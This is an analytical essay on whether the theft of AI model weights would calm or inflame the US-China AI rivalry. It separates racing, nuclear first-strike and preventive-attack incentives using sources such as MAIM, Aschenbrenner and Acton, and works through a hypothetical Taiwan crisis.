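Another difference is that the weaker side may not mind an exchange of attacks. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen, citing a commentary on MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). If the leader has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and mutual sabotage would leave both sides even, the follower's chance rises from 20% to 50%. A threat to retaliate against the follower's AI projects wouldn't deter it, so the leader would have to threaten something worse. In a nuclear exchange, by contrast, both sides would lose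 far more than they could gain.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping MAIM stable could require care. They want states to communicate clearly how they would escalate, put AI data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. This openness would help most with timing. If the state in the example could see that its rival was at least nine months from finishing, it could wait seven months before starting its two months of sabotage.

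The other measures involve tradeoffs. A clear red line makes a threat more credible, but Mueller points out that a rival can then safely go right up to it. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make attacking more acceptable. Mueller lists putting likely targets near civilians among the ways to make retaliation more credible and so deter an attack.

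Mazarr rejects having great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce controls on AI. He prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This would avoid the hair trigger, but only if each side believed the other's assurances. Hendrycks and colleagues are trying to deal with rivals who don't believe each other.

### How theft would change the threat of sabotage

If each side expects to copy whatever the other builds, neither can easily get a monopoly, so there is less need for MAIM's threat of sabotage. The follower would be under less pressure to act early and could watch a project for longer before deciding whether to sabotage it, because it might still be able to copy the result if it waited too long.

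But theft affects only the fear that the rival will dominate. If the follower is afraid that the rival will lose control of its AI, being able to copy the AI doesn't reduce that fear. The follower would have just as much reason to sabotage the project, and the leader would have reason to worry that the thief will lose control of its copy.

Theft could also make red lines harder to draw. A state might threaten to sabotage any training run above a certain size, and such a run would probably need a very large data centre. A thief could skip the run and start with a finished model. To an outsider, a data centre running the stolen model might look much like one running an ordinary chatbot. Each side would have to rely more on spies and less on what both could see, such as new buildings and power lines, so mistakes would be more likely.

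MAIM might work best with a moderate level of security. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends strong protection for model weights to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, but its threat of sabotage works only if states can still reach each other's projects. Security that stopped criminals but not the best state hackers would meet both needs. In February 2026, Anthropic described roughly this level as the aim of its own protections. Such security would probably also let states steal the weights, and a state that guarded its stolen copy poorly might then lose it to the same rogue actors the leader had kept out.

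### Making an attack less worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash propose making AI projects harder to destroy. If AGI depends on enormous computing power, a state could spread that power over many fortified data centres, with enough spare capacity to survive losing several. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, as part of a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

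This would reduce e in the rule. If spreading out the data centres cut the effect of a missile strike from 60 percentage points to 30, even the most fearful state in the table would gain only 27 from an attack and lose 40. Unlike theft, resilience can also protect a project against a rival that fears losing control of AI. But it would undermine MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the United States could deliberately keep its AI vulnerable, because so much of it is duplicated and privately owned.

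A state could also try to make its rival less afraid of falling behind. Mueller mentions joint AI development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. These could give the follower some of the benefits of theft, but with the leader's consent, so the leader wouldn't suddenly discover a theft. The follower would also know what it was getting. But Mueller warns that sharing technology tends to increase a rival's ability to attack as well as reduce its suspicions, and that either side can later break off an exchange.

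Resilience to attack may make theft easier. A company that runs its best model at twenty sites has more copies of the weights to protect, and more staff and equipment near them, than one that runs it at two. It could keep the weights at a few secure sites and use the others for less sensitive work, but an attacker would then have fewer sites to destroy.

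## Whether claims that theft stabilizes confuse different kinds of stability

The claim that theft "stabilizes" the AI rivalry could mean that theft slows the race, makes a first strike less tempting, or gives states less reason for a preventive attack. Most writers who see an advantage in weak security mean only that it slows the race. They rarely use the word "stable", so any confusion more likely comes from readers who summarize the argument as a claim about stability.

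### Claims that theft slows the race

The clearest version of the claim, in a short forum post, is that when a state improves the security of its own model weights, both it and its rival have more reason to race. This matches the earlier comparison of one-way and two-way theft.

The post describes the effect as plausible rather than likely, and doesn't claim that better security would be bad overall. Its argument and conclusion are only about arms-race stability.

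Jordan goes further mainly in the title, which suggests that securing AI companies "could actually make things worse". That would be true only if the extra racing did more harm than better security prevented, and *Hot Take* argues only that there would be extra racing. Jordan openly leaves out misuse, except to remark in favour of weak security that if theft is obviously easy, companies may realise that others will misuse a dangerous ability and decide not to create it.

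A bigger problem is that Jordan expects theft to remove a company's profits and a state's military advantage in the same way. A participant in another forum discussion likewise thought that leaks might cut AI companies' profits, and that this could matter more than keeping the models from spreading. Someone replied that a hacker skilled enough to steal OpenAI's weights was unlikely to post them online for everyone. A government that kept the weights to itself would take few of OpenAI's customers. The argument therefore confuses the race between companies with the race between states, but it doesn't confuse two kinds of stability.

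The sceptic in the earlier forum discussion went further and guessed that the best outcome would be for major nations to have access to each other's models, because each country could check what the others had and none would race for a lead that the others could quickly copy. The sceptic thought checking was the larger benefit. If so, most of the case for theft is a case for inspection, which might not require sharing the weights.

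Both reasons concern racing. The sceptic said so, and admitted not knowing whether better security would make the race better or worse. But readers could easily take "best" to cover crises too, especially because the sceptic compared access to AI models with counting a rival's warheads. Counting warheads can calm a crisis as well as an arms race if it shows that neither side could disarm the other. A copied AI model might calm the race but also help the thief find targets.

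Equality is also unlikely to improve relations by itself. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority. Relations got worse in the 1970s, after treaties had confirmed that each country was vulnerable to the other. The essay attributes both changes mainly to politics, so they don't show that equality is dangerous either.

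The participant who worried most about theft in that discussion argued more carefully that having several AGI projects probably helps if AI is unlikely to escape human control, if people are likely to use AI to seize power or invade other countries, or if being slightly ahead doesn't give an attacker a huge advantage. This claim covers much more than racing, but its conditions are explicit, so readers can see exactly what to dispute.

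### Theft as an obstacle to world domination

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the possibility of theft to argue that winning the race may not bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Suppose AI systems have numbered levels of ability. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A rival that can steal the leader's weights, and has the skill to use and improve them, may never fall far enough behind to be dominated.

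They express the effect as a game between two countries. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, if winning brings domination | 4 | 1 |
| Country races, if theft and other obstacles make domination less likely | 3 | 1 |

With the obstacles included, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. But racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it holds back, so on these numbers a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their case for holding back therefore also depends on their later argument that a country can influence its rival, partly by not racing itself and partly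 through deterrence and agreements.

The paper doesn't confuse the kinds of stability. It uses theft only to question the benefits of racing, and discusses preventive war and nuclear instability separately, as dangers of racing. A careless summary could still confuse them, because the drop from 4 to 3 also depends on the chance that a frightened rival would sabotage or bomb the leader's project. Bombing, like theft, makes domination harder, but it would be odd to call bombing stabilizing.

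The paper also describes how strong security could make preventive attack more dangerous. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a state determined to stop one might have only missiles left. Attacking a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a dangerous model could then start a nuclear war. This argument for leaving projects somewhat vulnerable could be right even if theft had no effect on the race.

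### Claims that theft destabilizes

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for AI companies to lock down their weights and methods. He worries most that China will steal an AI that can do the work of AI researchers, just before such systems start to improve very quickly. China could use the copy to speed up its own research, and the American lead would vanish. Both countries would then rush to superintelligence. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months would leave none.

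This claim is about the pace of the race after a theft. It is fairly precise, because Aschenbrenner says which model matters and thinks that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would have done little for China. He is less convincing about what China could do with a stolen model. He thinks China may be able to build more computing capacity than the United States, which would let it win from an equal start. So far the United States is well ahead in capacity, so a theft might narrow its lead without removing it.

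His argument is compatible with the forum post on security, because the post is about what states do when they expect theft. Aschenbrenner even describes how that expectation could slow the leader down. If the United States comes close to superintelligence with weak security, it will have to either press on and let China steal the result or wait until its security is good enough. He sees waiting as a serious danger because the United States could lose its lead, but someone more worried about haste might welcome the delay.

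Aschenbrenner also warns that weapons invented by a stolen superintelligence could spread to dozens of rogue states. This proliferation danger would remain even if theft made the United States and China less inclined to race. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* gives a Cold War example of a conflict between preventing proliferation and keeping crises stable. The United States wanted to keep West Germany from building its own bomb, so it promised to defend the country with American nuclear weapons. To make the promise believable, it planned to attack Soviet forces early in a war. As a result, fewer countries had the bomb, but a crisis between the superpowers was more dangerous.

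*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the scenario *AI 2027* to show how competition could lead to a loss of control over AI. In the scenario, a foreign power gets the weights of a model called Agent-2, which sets off a sprint to copy the model and scale it up. This example too concerns the race after a theft. It shows how theft might speed up a race, but it isn't evidence that theft would do so.

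The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that copying through distillation is at the core of the accused companies' strategy and makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies represent one side of the dispute. If they are right, copying helps followers catch up, but that doesn't show that the leader speeds up in response or that either side is more ready to attack.

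Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues contains the clearest mistake in wording. It warns of a "preemptive war" to stop another state from getting AI that would pose an intolerable future threat. The usual term is preventive war, and the difference affects the remedy. Brundage thinks a state might attack because it feared that a rival's AI could soon disable its nuclear weapons, or that the rival's economy was about to grow much faster. Making submarines harder to find would help only with the first fear.

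Brundage also expects weak security to keep other states close behind the United States, and thinks they might use stolen AI more recklessly. But the war he describes would come from fear of a large gap. By his own reasoning, weak security could make that war less likely but reckless use of AI more likely, a tradeoff he doesn't discuss.

He does suggest that the United States and China might both benefit if each had strong security against the other. He compares this to nuclear command systems, which each country generally wants the other to keep secure. The comparison works well for keeping AI away from terrorists but less well between the two rivals, because secure AGI weights protect their owner's lead, while a secure command system doesn't put its owner further ahead. Securing weights may therefore encourage racing, even though securing command systems makes nuclear crises safer. Brundage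 makes a narrower case for security in his blog post, where he argues that it matters who has the most capable weights and makes no claim about crises.

| Source | What theft changes | What the claim is about | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on weight security | How much is at stake in winning or losing | Racing, before a theft | Only if a reader calls the effect "stabilizing" |
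| *Hot Take* | The reward for building AGI | Racing and investment, before a theft | The title suggests a verdict on security as a whole |
| Sceptic in the forum discussion | What rivals know, and how long a lead lasts | Racing, before and after a theft | A reader could take "best" to cover crises |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | The chance of a decisive lead | Racing, before a theft | None in the paper, but bombing supports the same step as theft |
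| Situational Awareness | The time left for safety, and who has AGI | Racing after a theft, and proliferation | A reader could merge the two dangers |
| *Mutually Assured Deregulation* | How fast a follower can advance | Racing, after a theft | A reader could treat the scenario as evidence |
| Brundage's chapter in Kreps and colleagues | How close rivals are, and how careful | Reckless use of AI | Brundage calls preventive war "preemptive" |

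### Whether one word can cover them all

Writers on AI and nuclear weapons often use "stability" without saying which kind they mean. Kreps and colleagues didn't ask the contributors to their edited volume to share a definition, though they note that the word generally refers to conflict between states. Mueller counts any hostilities that wouldn't otherwise occur as instability. Kreps argues that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly could improve "strategic stability" by reducing misunderstandings. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review doesn't define the term either, although Acton found 49 uses of "stable" and related words in its main text.

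The best defence of using the single word "stability" for both crises and arms races is Acton's argument that instability in both comes from the same fear, acting over different lengths of time. He proposes calling a relationship stable if neither side has or sees a reason to change its nuclear forces, including by using them, out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This shared definition is useful because making weapons harder to destroy can help with both problems.

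*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that fears a rival's AI will start speeding up its own development. The state might act against the rival before this happens, or take risks to reach that point first. The fear of losing a race to AGI might therefore explain both preventive attack and racing, much as a single fear explains both problems in Acton's account.

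But this fear isn't always about a first strike. The same paper describes two assurances that states might want from each other. The first is that AI won't significantly change the balance of power. The second is that, even if the balance does change, AI won't threaten any state's sovereignty, above all by undermining its nuclear deterrent. A state given only the second assurance could still worry about becoming much poorer and weaker than its rival.

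Acton's link therefore holds if a state's main fear is that a rival could use AGI to find or disable the state's nuclear weapons. Better-protected weapons would then make the state less likely to strike in a crisis and less desperate to win the race. The link does not hold if the state instead fears economic decline, propaganda or the loss of a non-nuclear ally, because protecting its weapons does little to prevent these. Theft can also give a follower that copies the leader's AGI less reason to fear losing the race, while the leader may have more reason to fear for its nuclear forces.

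Acton warns against defining "stability" too broadly. Some Cold War strategists wanted the United States to be able to destroy enough Soviet weapons in a first strike to limit the damage from retaliation. They accepted a slightly higher risk that Moscow would strike first in a crisis, in the hope of greatly reducing the risk that it would invade Western Europe. If "stability" covers both risks, this tradeoff is hard even to describe. Acton thinks a less grandiose name than "strategic stability", such as "deterrence stability", might have been better from the start.

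### A theft discovered during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, and two weeks later the United States discovers that China copied America's best AI model in the spring. The model is very good at AI research and hacking, but it can't find submarines. Whether the theft is stabilizing depends on whether we look at the incentive to race, to strike first or to launch a preventive attack.

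Before the discovery, each country thought there was a 50% chance that the loser would soon copy the winner's AGI. In the RAND model with theft added, racing then gained a country 8 points, less than the 10 it lost by racing against a careful rival. After the discovery, the Americans lock down their laboratories and the Chinese do the same to protect their copy. Both now put the chance of another theft at 10%, which raises the gain from racing to 14.4 points, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

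A nuclear first strike is no more tempting than before. Neither side can find the other's submarines, so F stays at 95 and S at 100 for both. The crisis and the news of the theft raise each side's estimate of the chance of an enemy attack from 10% to 40%, but striking first would make sense only if that estimate were above 95%.

The theft shifts the motive for preventive attack from China to the United States. Suppose each country would lose 100 if its rival got far ahead and used the lead against it, and each thinks a rival that far ahead would do so with 80% probability. Hacking the rival's data centres would bring the attacker a loss of 5. In the winter, an attack by China would have lowered the American chance of getting far ahead by 15 percentage points, a benefit of 12. Now that China has the copy, the same attack would lower that chance by only 5 points, a benefit of 4. The figures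 are reversed for the United States, because the data centres running the stolen model are now worth attacking.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is racing always the better choice? | No before the discovery, yes after | No before the discovery, yes after |
| Does a nuclear first strike make sense? | No before or after | No before or after |
| Is hacking the rival's data centres worthwhile? | No before the theft, yes after | Yes before the theft, no after |

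If both countries raced, the American lead might grow again and restore China's motive to attack. American hacking during the blockade could also look to China like the start of a war, making it think an attack even more likely.

The answer about first strikes changes if the model can also pick out American ships and aircraft from satellite images. The submarines are still safe, so a nuclear first strike remains a bad idea, but China might now gain more from striking American bases and ships before they could intervene. If this lowered its F for a conventional war from 70 to 50, with S at 100, its threshold would fall from 70% to 50%. If China thought there was a 60% chance of American intervention, then before the theft it would have waited, but now it would do better to attack. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that American forces in the western Pacific are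 already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, but the United States could protect them much better even with current technology.

If war broke out, an attack on a data centre might have little to do with the theft. Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan just to weaken it or force concessions. Such an attack wouldn't show that fear of losing the AI race had caused the war.

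### What a claim about theft needs to specify

To be testable, a claim that theft stabilizes or destabilizes a rivalry should answer four questions:

- Is it about racing, a first strike or a preventive attack? An argument about one of these isn't evidence about the others.
- Is it about the expectation of theft, or about what happens after a theft? In the Taiwan case, expecting theft gave both countries a reason to hold back, and discovering one led them to race.
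- Can both sides steal, or only one? If only one can, theft has to be much more likely before it gives both countries a reason to slow down.
- What can the stolen model do, and does the thief have the chips, sensors and skills to use it? A model that speeds up research affects the race, while a model that finds ships may affect who shoots first.

A claim that met these conditions might be that the United States and China each have less reason to neglect safety to finish first if each expects to copy the other's AGI within months and both have enough chips to make full use of a copy. Evidence about chips, spying or AI companies' security could count against this claim, unlike evidence about submarines.
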